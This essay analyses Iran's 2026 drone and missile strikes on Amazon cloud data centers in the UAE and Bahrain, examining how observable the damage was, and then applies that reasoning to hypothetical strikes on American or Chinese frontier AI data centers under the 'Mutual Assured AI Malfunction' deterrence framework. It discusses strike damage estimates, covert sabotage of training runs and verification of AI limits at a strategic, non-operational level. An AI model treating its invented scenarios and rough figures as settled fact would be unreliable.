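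## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in 2026

Iran attacked several of Amazon's data centers in the Gulf during the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. In South Asia, evidence about damage came mainly from wreckage, residents and satellites. When a data center stops working, its customers also notice almost at once, so these attacks are an early test of how hard such damage is to hide.

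Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents out computing power and storage. It groups its data centers into regions, such as Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and divides each region into at least three availability zones, which are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other. When one data center fails, others nearby normally take over its work, so customers might hardly notice a hit on one building. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at Notre Dame, said in *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) that losing a single center would matter fairly little, but that losing several could leave too little capacity.

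### From a power fault to a drone strike

The first hit came at about 4.30 p.m. UAE time on 1 March. Roughly an hour later, the data company Snowflake, an AWS customer, was already telling its users about failures, according to its public incident log, *AWS* (2026). Amazon did not mention an attack at first. In an early message copied by the monitoring service IsDown (2026), it reported a "localized power issue" in one zone and expected recovery to take several hours. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, Amazon then wrote of "objects that struck the data center", causing sparks and a fire, and firefighters had cut the power.

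Amazon named drones as the cause almost 36 hours after the first hit. W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* (2026) gives the time of the statement as 4.19 p.m. Pacific time on 2 March. Amazon wrote that drones had "directly struck" two facilities in the UAE and that another had landed close to a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identifies the drones used in the UAE as Shahed 136s and says it is unclear whether the one in Bahrain narrowly missed its target.

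Customers could detect the outage within about an hour, but they depended on Amazon for an explanation. In the meantime, a government that wanted to deny an attack could have blamed a power fault, much like the accidental fire in the invented case of the ammunition store. That story could not have lasted long, because Iranian missiles and drones were hitting targets around Dubai that day and reporters quickly made the connection. Amazon also needed its customers to move their work to other countries, which a local power failure would hardly have required.

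The failures were too widespread to overlook. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain. Amazon's basic services for running programs, storing files and managing databases failed. Systems also failed at Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank, the payment platforms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, an app for taxis and food delivery. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services were disrupted. Christian describes global disruption, but Chan found the effects localized and limited compared with earlier AWS failures caused by software.

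The public learned much less about any military effects, and nobody has shown publicly whether the strikes interrupted military computing. Kahn reports that the American military used AWS for some of its work, including running Anthropic's AI model Claude for intelligence. Iran's Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centers supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities. Amazon declined to comment on this.

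Satellite images mainly show physical damage, but in this case the public learned most about disrupted services. Iran could show that banking apps had stopped working, but not that it had hindered American targeting, which was closer to its stated reason for the attack.

### How long repairs would take

Amazon's estimates grew from hours to months, and by September it had given up on part of the data.

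| Date in 2026 | What Amazon expected | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Recovery in several hours | IsDown |
| Early March | At least a day | Alkira |
| 2 March | A "prolonged" recovery | Bloomberg Law |
| 30 April | Several months | Arab News |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone | Markovic |

Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a networking company's notice to its customers, gives the one-day estimate. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) gives the longer forecast. Amazon had stopped billing in both regions by the end of April, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that the permanent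 data losses became public 198 days after the first strike.

An outage quickly shows that a site has stopped working, but it is poor evidence of how badly an attack damaged it. A cut power line and a burnt server hall look the same to a customer who can't log in. An attacker can also disable a data center without touching the servers by hitting exposed cooling equipment. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that destroying part of the cooling system could shut a data center down completely. Amazon may have understood the damage before it published each estimate, but its engineers also had to wait for safety checks and for permission to restore power.

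### Bahrain goes offline

Amazon's Bahrain region kept working at first because only one of its zones had failed. On 23 March Alkira noticed trouble in a second zone. Amazon confirmed that the conflict had disrupted the region, but customers could see the disruption before Amazon listed it on its public dashboard. W.Media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* found no new event there, and the last update was from 3 March.

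On 1 April Iranian missiles hit a site in Bahrain that hosts AWS equipment and belongs to Batelco, the country's main telecoms operator. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which runs its missile force, had threatened American technology companies the day before. *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services In First Strike* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the strike damaged servers. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* adds that Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike.

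By 2 April the software company Kong was telling customers that its Middle East service faced an "indefinite outage" (*Major outage in Konnect Middle East region*, 2026). Amazon later dated the second zone's disruption to April, although Alkira had noticed trouble more than a week earlier. Perhaps the zone was faltering in late March and failed completely after the missiles hit.

### The missiles of July

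The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 17 June, but it was already weakening when Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait on 28 June in response to American air strikes (Gambrell and Lidman, *Iran attacks Bahrain and Kuwait in response to U.S. airstrikes*, 2026). It collapsed after an alleged Iranian attack on three ships on 7 July. On 21 July the IRGC said that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's "central data infrastructure" in Bahrain. Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026) reported no immediate comment from Bahrain, the United States or Amazon.

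The IRGC had already said in April that it had destroyed an Amazon data center in Bahrain, according to Particle.news' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guard Claims Strike on Amazon Cloud Site in Bahrain*. Both statements could be true if they refer to different buildings, but the repetition is a reason to treat "destroyed" with some caution.

The IRGC then published sharp satellite images through the Tasnim news agency, showing heavy damage at two data centers in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Bloomberg compared them with free but coarser images from Sentinel-2. According to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, Bloomberg Economics analyst Adam Farrar found evidence of damage at both sites, in places and at times consistent with Iran's pictures, but could not tell how extensive it was. Amazon again declined to comment.

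Iran almost certainly hit both sites, but the independent evidence does not show that it destroyed them. The case resembles a dispute over damage, except that nobody offered a competing account.

In March, customers' reports of outages would have supplied the missing evidence. By July, most customers had moved elsewhere and almost no services were still running in Bahrain. BTW Media points out that the region was already unavailable, so the reported strike was not evidence of a new outage, and that Amazon had posted no update linking the July claim to further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* found no apparent effect on Amazon's services.

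Some invented numbers show how much information this removed. Suppose an observer thinks a missile had an even chance of wrecking a site. While the site is running, let an outage follow 90 per cent of wrecking hits and only 5 per cent of other attacks. If customers then report an outage, the probability that the missile wrecked the site rises to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

If customers report no failures, the probability falls to about 0.10. But if the region is already offline, customers see the same failure whatever the missile did, so the probability stays at 0.5.

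The difference also explains Amazon's silence in July fairly well. Amazon had to warn customers in March, when they could still copy their data elsewhere. In July it had hardly any customers in Bahrain to warn, and describing the damage would mainly have helped Iran judge whether to fire again.

### Counting the strikes

Reports differ on how often Iran attacked Amazon because some count buildings, others count strikes or whole episodes, and some cover only Bahrain. The most precise dates for July come from the conflict monitor Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), which ICT Business cites.

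| Date in 2026 | Place | Reported event | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | UAE, two sites | Direct drone hits | Amazon |
| 1–2 March | Bahrain, one site | Drone landed nearby | Amazon |
| 23 March | Bahrain, second zone | Disruption, cause not specified | Alkira, Amazon |
| 1 April | Bahrain, Batelco site | Missiles | News reports, Bahrain's report of a fire |
| 18 July | Askar | Strike | ACLED |
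| 21 July | Askar | Strike | ACLED, IRGC claim |
| 24 July | Zallaq | Projectiles | ACLED |

There were seven strikes if the two UAE hits are counted separately, or eight if an attack also caused the disruption of 23 March. They fell on or near at least four sites: two facilities in the UAE that Amazon said were directly hit, and one site each at Zallaq and Askar. The April site may have been the one at Askar, which Batelco also runs.

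This list helps explain most of the published totals. *Amazon Facilities in Bahrain Hit Again as Iran Follows Through on Threat*, an automated news summary from early April, counts four attacks, at least three of them in Bahrain. That total works if the UAE hits count as one attack and the March disruption as another. *Des images satellites semblent confirmer les affirmations de l'Iran*, a French report on Developpez.com, calls the July attack the third reported on Amazon in Bahrain, presumably after those of March and April. *Iran Reports “Destruction” of AWS Data Center in Bahrain*, from the technology site it-daily, describes the July attack as only the second incident of its kind, apparently leaving out April. Shopifreaks' *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026) mentions the fourth data center hit since the war began, which could refer to the four sites.

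ACLED's dates also complicate Iran's claim. If they are right, the IRGC announced on 21 July that it had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure, but didn't hit Zallaq until three days later. The later pictures of Zallaq therefore can't confirm the announcement, and at most confirm what Iran did afterwards.

### What Washington could keep out of sight

Planet Labs extended its delay on new images of the Gulf from 96 hours to 14 days in March, then began withholding them indefinitely on 4 April, and its explanation changed. In March a spokesperson said the longer delay was "Planet's decision", made after talking to experts inside and outside government, and that no government had ordered it, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. In April Planet told customers that the American government had asked all satellite image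 providers to withhold pictures of the conflict region. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that Planet's competitor Vantor denied being contacted.

But Vantor also restricted who could order new pictures or buy old ones of places where allied forces were operating or adversaries were attacking. It exempted journalists in its news programme from delays, but it had never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. Planet promised to release images case by case for urgent needs or in the public interest. Some people could therefore still get images despite the "indefinite" restrictions, but the firms chose who.

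The restrictions made little difference to what people knew about the first strikes, because Amazon had described the damage on 2 March, four days before Planet imposed any delay. They could have mattered more later. Under the 14-day rule, a picture of Bahrain taken on 23 March would have become available on 6 April, but the indefinite hold began on 4 April. People still knew that the cloud region was failing, because Alkira and Kong had told their customers and Bahrain had reported a fire after the April strike.

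By July, the sharpest published pictures of the damaged sites came from Iran. SatNews reported that month that Planet had restored its Middle East images, but Bloomberg's independent check still relied on Sentinel-2. By 26 July, RT en Español's *IMÁGENES satelitales revelan los daños causados por un ataque iraní* (2026), a Russian state media report, was presenting images of Zallaq as proof of damage. Withholding American images did not stop Iran from finding others, but it made Iran's account harder for the public to check. This can hurt the government behind the restriction if the attacker exaggerates.

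Washington could therefore create some ambiguity about physical damage, but almost none about whether a commercial service was working. The doubt in July depended at least as much on the earlier destruction. If the cloud region had been running normally, customers in several countries would have known within the hour whether Iran had knocked it out, even without satellite images.

A government might try to extend its control by asking the cloud company to stay silent. That would work better for hiding the cause of an outage, which Amazon took a day and a half to confirm, than for hiding the outage itself. Companies such as Snowflake and Kong publish their own incident logs, and asking all of them to pretend that their services are running would be futile because their customers can see that they aren't.

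### What each government told its public

Tehran wanted attention for the strikes and offered a new justification each time. In March, Fars said the aim was to expose the data centers' military role. In April, the IRGC presented an attack on an Amazon site as retaliation for assassinations and described it as its first action against such companies, according to Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*. That description fits poorly with Fars's claim that Iran had aimed at Amazon in March. In July, Iran said it was retaliating for the American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. Each time, Tehran told Iranians that it had answered an attack, and a well-known American company was a useful target for that story.

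Bahrain said much less. After the April strike, its Interior Ministry blamed Iranian aggression for a fire that civil defence crews had fought at a company's facility, but did not discuss Amazon's losses. In July, Bahraini officials did not publicly confirm the claimed strike. The UAE seems to have responded practically. By September it was considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

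American officials did not mention Amazon when they explained their July attacks. According to *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026), Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, said ten straight nights of strikes were meant to weaken Iran's ability to attack shipping. It also said it had targeted the forces behind a 17 July attack on American troops in Jordan. No report cited here identifies an American or Gulf attack as retaliation specifically for the strikes on the data centers.

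American and Israeli strikes also hit at least two data centers in Tehran, according to the non-profit Holistic Resilience, which Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* cites. But the Iranian statements about Amazon gave other reasons for attacking it.

The United States was already bombing Iran, so it could respond to everything at once without naming each grievance. The lack of specific retaliation therefore does not show that governments regard such attacks as minor. Truman was in a similar position over Korea, where the public could already see American forces fighting. American leaders also had no obvious need for a face-saving exit from the Amazon strikes, because nothing suggests that voters expected a separate response to the strikes.

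Tehran's July claim gave it a success to announce, and because the damage was uncertain, the claim was not plainly false. But neither the claim nor the uncertainty helped end the fighting. On the same day, the IRGC claimed several waves of attacks on American bases in Bahrain and Kuwait. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 18, 2026* (2026) had already recorded Iranian attacks on American facilities in Bahrain and Jordan on 17 and 18 July. President Trump had declared the ceasefire "over", and both governments were still using force to pursue their aims.

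### Amazon's losses since July

In a 15 September update reproduced in Sentivel's *Service disruption*, Amazon wrote that it could not restore anything held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. It wrote that the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". The company is still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged equipment. It promised more news about the UAE in the coming months and about Bahrain in early 2027.

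Amazon has not said how much data it lost or how many customers were affected, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain*. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or data they could still reach. But Christian describes banks, hospitals and government agencies that could not simply move to a working region abroad because local law required them to keep data within the country.

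The September update leaves unclear whether the July missiles destroyed the Bahrain sites. In April Amazon still expected to restore the region in several months, and after July it gave up on the data there, which suggests that the July strikes were the cause. But Amazon also wrote off a zone in the UAE, and ACLED recorded July strikes on Amazon sites only in Bahrain. A fuller inspection of the damage from March and April could therefore explain both losses. In its account of Bahrain, Amazon mentions the zones disrupted in those two months and does not say that the July strikes caused the loss.

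*Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), published by Iranian state television's PressTV, reported that Amazon had acknowledged the destruction of its infrastructure. This is an exaggeration for the UAE, where repairs continue in two zones, but it is closer to the truth about Bahrain. Amazon's admission supported Iran's victory claim more strongly than any satellite image, though Amazon made it because customers needed to know that their data was gone.

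### Why a clash between nuclear rivals could differ

Iran had no nuclear weapons, so American leaders could keep bombing without fearing an Iranian nuclear reply. In the earlier calculation, that fear is part of C, the cost of another round. A nuclear-armed attacker would raise C and give both governments more reason to use any doubt about the damage to claim victory and stop. The Amazon case can show how long the doubt lasted, but not how leaders who feared a nuclear reply would have used it.

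The strikes are also not a clean test of whether hidden damage helps leaders stop fighting, because there was no fight over data centers separate from the wider war. The fighting paused in June, but nothing in the reports cited here suggests that either government's account of the Amazon strikes was a reason.

The data centers were in Bahrain and the UAE, but an American company owned the equipment. Many of the people who lost services lived in the Gulf, while the United States had the most powerful forces. American voters might demand revenge much more strongly for a strike on American soil. Residents' videos would reach them within minutes, and the damage would probably be harder to hide or ignore than damage in the Gulf.

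These were also commercial cloud sites, and their many customers made the March outages public. An AI training site used mainly by its owner might have few outside customers who would notice an outage.

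## A strike on a rival's frontier AI data center

Iran hit Amazon's cloud sites as part of a wider war. A year before that war, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described threats against such sites as a way to stop a rival from getting too far ahead in AI. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

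Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that built it could dominate every other state if it kept control of the AI, and would endanger them all if it lost control. Rivals would have reason to sabotage the project in either case, and a government that expected sabotage would not race to build superintelligence.

The paper's ladder of options rises from spying through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes to wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues call strikes on data centers "likely unnecessary" and want states to improve their cyberattacks so they can avoid such strikes. A strike would probably mean that both the threat and the milder measures had failed. The public would also be more likely to notice a strike than any lower step, so leaders on both sides would badly need a face-saving exit.

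### What outsiders could see

A frontier AI data center, a very large site for training or running the most capable models, is hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group identifies these sites in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, and supplements the images with building permits and company statements. The group sometimes uses heat images from drones to tell whether a site is running. Much of this evidence would still be available after a strike.

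| Evidence | What it could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Roofs and walls | Which halls the attacker hit | How many chips inside still work |
| Cooling equipment | Whether fans are turning | What the chips are working on |
| Generators and substations | Whether the site could still have power | Whether the surviving halls are using it |
| Outages | Whether customers have lost a service | Training work, which has no customers |
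| Permits and company statements | Roughly what the site held before | Whatever the company leaves out |

A strike on the data center may not destroy the most valuable things developed there. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and a company can keep copies in several places. Developers also save their progress during training, so a strike might destroy an hour's work or a month's, depending on where they stored the last copy. Satellite images can't show whether the weights survive elsewhere or how much work was lost.

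Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has moved its work. The industry is increasingly focused on training one model across several buildings or campuses, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent, so an interrupted project could well resume at a site the database doesn't list.

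An attacker might be unable to show that it had hit the right project. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that one site can run many jobs at once for different users. Cloud companies often don't disclose who rents which site.

### American and Chinese sites

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The table combines Epoch AI's current list of the largest known sites with its entry for *Huawei Horinger*, one of China's largest.

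| Site | Power for computing | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 170 MW | 81,000 |

In November, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) put Horinger at roughly 7 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the share to about 5.5 per cent. These numbers are rough, because estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value only about four times in five.

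China may have much bigger sites than Horinger, but the public evidence for them is thin. Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, has reportedly finished a one-gigawatt site and switched on part of it. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* traces this to one anonymous source, who did not say who made the chips. DeepSeek reportedly plans another site of about one gigawatt, but The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* also attributes this to unnamed people, not the company.

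Chinese companies do announce sites when it suits them. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) reports that the energy company Envision opened a campus in August with a planned capacity of two gigawatts, and called it the world's most productive of its kind.

The difference is clearest in how Epoch AI decides that a building is operating. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* cites an interview in which the head of Amazon's cloud division said about 500,000 chips were running at New Carlisle, and an air quality permit that lists the power planned for the next buildings. At Horinger, analysts looked for blurred fan blades and parked cars in satellite pictures and read a local government notice.

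After a strike on an American site, staff and residents would talk, and a listed company would have to tell its shareholders about a loss of billions of dollars. Washington might persuade American satellite firms to withhold pictures, as it did during the war with Iran, but China has its own satellites. After a strike on a Chinese site, Beijing could keep reporters away and limit what Chinese companies said, but it has much less influence over the foreign satellite firms that photograph such sites.

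Chinese officials would have a further reason to keep quiet if a damaged site held smuggled chips, because an honest list of losses could expose the smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Half of a one-gigawatt site

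In a hypothetical case, a Chinese strike damages nine of the 18 halls at an American data center and kills nobody. The site has one gigawatt of power for computing and is about the size of New Carlisle.

In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt of computing costs $38 billion, of which $26 billion pays for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utilities. The nine halls therefore account for up to $19 billion. A satellite picture would show nine damaged roofs, which could fit very different losses:

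| Invented damage in the nine halls | Construction | Computing equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the construction value, a tenth of the equipment | $3 billion | $1.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Three quarters of the construction value, half the equipment | $4.5 billion | $6.5 billion | $11 billion |
| Everything | $6 billion | $13 billion | $19 billion |

The last row is a ceiling, because the construction figure includes land and power connections that would probably survive.

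At New Carlisle's ratio of chips to power, the nine halls would hold about 395,000 H100 equivalents. Losing them would matter less to an owner with more chips elsewhere. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google has about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, which is therefore about 20 million. The five largest American owners hold 71 per cent of that total, so the four besides Google average about 2.3 million each. An owner of that size would lose 17 per cent of its capacity if the strike destroyed every chip in the nine halls, and less than 2 per cent if nine in ten survived.

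A developer that rents the whole site could lose a larger share of its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts Anthropic's use at about 1.19 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. For a developer of that size, the same halls are a third of its capacity. All these totals have grown since, so the shares would be smaller today.

Growth would also shorten the delay. Let f be the share of its capacity that the developer loses, and g the factor by which its capacity would have grown in a year. If it keeps buying chips as planned, it returns to its old level after

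ln(1 + f) / ln(g) years.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. With f at 0.33 and g at 4, the developer regains its old capacity in about two and a half months. If its capacity only doubles each year, it needs about five. The delay is shorter for a later goal. If the developer had needed twice its old capacity to train the model that China feared, the strike would delay reaching that capacity by about 1.3 months with yearly quadrupling and 2.6 months with yearly doubling.

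The true delay could well be longer, because the formula leaves out lost training progress and staff time, and investors might hesitate to pay for new halls while missiles could still hit them. The developer would know f and g fairly well, but outsiders would not know either with any precision.

### What each government could claim

China's most believable statement might be: "We struck a site where a rival was building a weapon that could have ended our independence. We destroyed half of it. We harmed no civilians, and the operation is over." Anyone with a satellite picture could confirm that the halls were damaged, but few people could check what the developer had been training there.

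The American government could say, "The attack failed. Nobody died, half the site is running tonight, and the company's models are safe elsewhere." The company could support this claim by keeping its public services online, perhaps by using some of its research chips to serve customers for a few weeks.

Denying a strike would not work at an American site, where thousands of people might hear it or work nearby. Denial is more likely to work at a remote Chinese site, where officials could blame a fire. If the attacker also stayed quiet, the two governments would have something like the tacit collusion of the Korean air war. But an electrical fault would be an unlikely explanation for nine wrecked halls, and a foreign satellite firm could publish pictures of them within days.

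The damage would be much easier to dispute. China could imply a loss of $19 billion and the United States could admit to $4 billion, and the roofs would look the same either way. The owner's accounts might settle the matter, but only weeks later, when the fighting could already be over. India and Pakistan stopped within days. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large AI sites far from cities to keep people out of the line of fire. Fewer residents would then be nearby to film the damage, which might also help both governments maintain their claims.

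The two claims also use different measures of success. China cites the data halls it wrecked and the United States cites the work that survived, so both claims can be true. The South Asian cases suggest that this is a promising point for both sides to stop.

### A strike that has to work

A punitive strike can succeed simply by being carried out, as Pakistan's missile attack of 10 May 2025 seems to have done. A strike under MAIM succeeds only if it delays the rival's project. The United States could therefore safely claim that a punitive Chinese strike had failed, but the same claim would be dangerous after a strike meant to cause delay. If Chinese leaders believed it, they would have as much reason to attack as they had before the strike.

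The earlier calculation can include this. An attacker's leader stops if

L(1 − p) + (1 − q)T < C,

where L, p and C are as before and the new term replaces D. T is the harm the leader expects if the rival's project goes ahead on time, and q is the leader's own estimate of the chance that the strike delayed it enough.

Suppose L is 10, p is 0.9 and C is 7. After a punitive strike, T is zero and the left side is 1, so the leader stops. If T is 20, the leader stops only when q is above 0.7, and if T is 100, only when q is above 0.94. A leader would order a strike on a rival's frontier AI data center only out of great fear of the rival's project, and the greater that fear, the surer the leader must be of success before stopping.

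In South Asia, doubt about the damage could help end the fighting because it was the public in each country that was unsure. A Chinese leader might persuade the public that a strike on a data center had worked without knowing whether it had. Pakistan's generals were in a similar position on 7 May 2025, when their public had a victory but they apparently wanted more. A leader who can't tell whether the rival's project has stopped has a reason to attack again, so uncertainty about damage inside the data halls would make this kind of fighting harder to end.

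The American boast may do less harm than it seems to, though. Washington would say that nothing important was lost whether or not this was true, so a competent intelligence service would learn very little from it. Evidence that is hard to fake, such as a much better model released a month later, would lower q. The boast might still reduce p by embarrassing Chinese leaders at home.

An American government that understood this could condemn the attack, praise the workers, announce its response, and say nothing about whether the project was on schedule. India did something similar in May 2025, when its air force said all its pilots were home and did not discuss its lost jets. But the company's investors and customers would want to hear that work was continuing as before, and the opposition would ask why the government wouldn't say so.

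Fear of nuclear war could end the fighting anyway. If C is 30 and T is 100, the leader stops once q exceeds 0.71. Critics of MAIM think this fear would mostly prevent the first strike. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They also point out that owners can rebuild destroyed sites and move training elsewhere, which makes a threat to strike less convincing.

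A defender of MAIM could answer that the difficulty of stopping helps deter the first strike. A government that knows one strike would probably lead to a second has more reason to negotiate beforehand. This is a reasonable argument about deterrence, but it is of little use to leaders once deterrence has failed.

Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks a clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, so a rival can't easily say which step is too far. The same vagueness would make it hard for an attacker to claim success at the end of a clash if it never said what it wanted stopped.

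In a comment under their article, someone who appears to be one of the MAIM paper's authors proposes a red line against an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. The commenter predicts that this would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. An attacker that had declared this line beforehand could at least say what success would mean. Confirming success would still require spies or inspectors, since a data hall running automated research looks much like one answering customers' questions.

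### Settling for less

The attacker could choose an aim it can achieve in a day. For example, it could say it struck to show it was serious, and that it has now done so. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, makes a related point in defence of MAIM: a country that escalates gradually shows its rival where its limits are and leaves time to negotiate. On this view, the strike on the nine halls is a warning, and it succeeds even if the developer recovers by spring.

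A warning works only if it changes what the rival does next. If the developer rebuilds and carries on, the attacker must strike harder or accept that its warning was ignored. The attacker would also be in a commitment trap, because it had told its public that the strike stopped a mortal danger, and the danger would have reappeared. Data centers take months or years to build, so this crisis might come later than the next one in Kashmir would, leaving more time for diplomacy.

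Retaliation could give the victim a success to claim. Suppose the United States responds to a Chinese strike by damaging half of a one-gigawatt site in China. Each government could then show its public pictures of the other's damaged data halls. China's success would have come first and the United States' later, much as Pakistan's came before India's in May 2025.

But an equal number of halls is not an equal loss. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, half a gigawatt in China holds about 240,000 H100 equivalents. The United States has received about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI. Applied to a world total of 20 million, the shares give this comparison:

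| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| National total, H100 equivalents | 14.4 million | 2 million |
| Lost with half a one-gigawatt site | 395,000 | 240,000 |
| Share of national total | 2.7% | 12% |

The United States has 7.2 times as much computing power as China before the exchange and about 7.9 times as much afterwards. If China attacked because it feared falling behind, it is now further behind, even though both publics would see the exchange as even. Its leaders could publicly call the result a draw while having more reason to worry than before. They may care less about national totals than about the leading American project, but the wider gap still counts against the expectation that matched strikes calm things down.

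A negotiated limit deals with the problem more directly, because it can give the attacker the delay that the strike could not guarantee. China could say that its action had brought the United States to the table. Delaney suggests that an American government might present the same agreement as a slowdown prompted by its own worries about safety. In survey experiments, Americans readily forgave a president who backed down for a good reason, although none had just seen their own country attacked.

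Delaney adds that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI work too. The American government could then describe China's limits as a concession it had won. In the calculation, an agreement raises q without requiring the United States to admit that the strike did any damage.

It would work only if each side could check that the other was complying. Hendrycks and colleagues want mutual inspection, and suggest that AI systems might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it broke the rules, without revealing company secrets. Satellite images could be one of several methods, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. But if inspectors confirmed that a project had stopped, the victim would find it harder to tell its public that nothing was lost. Sending the reports only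 to the two governments would partly avoid this problem, if nobody leaked them.

Politics could prevent a deal that both governments wanted. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents might portray negotiation as weakness and as giving in to blackmail. They also think anti-war feeling could push an American government into a settlement it should refuse. Both pressures would be much stronger after a strike on American soil.

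Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China fears being left powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it then carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States then backs down. The probability of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgments, but they imply a 40 per cent chance that the United States would not back down even after a serious and effective attack. By the earlier arithmetic, losing half of one site would probably not cause a six-month delay, so an attacker seeking that delay would have to hit many more sites and would find it harder to describe the attack as limited.

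### Covert sabotage

An attacker that wanted to avoid a public crisis could try to sabotage the project secretly. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. They note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so many cyberattacks could be mistaken for ordinary problems.

Both governments could easily deny such an attack. The victim's public would see no ruined building, so it would not demand revenge, and the company may prefer to blame a disappointing model on technical problems. If the victim's government discovers the truth, it can keep quiet, as Washington did about the Soviet pilots.

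The same secrecy makes the attack a poor message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival sabotages one large training run in ten, that 80 per cent of sabotaged runs disappoint, and that 30 per cent of the others do too. A developer whose run has disappointed should put the chance of sabotage at

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 0.23.

The developer will most likely look for a bug, fix something and try again. It loses time, but neither it nor its government learns that a rival objects to the project.

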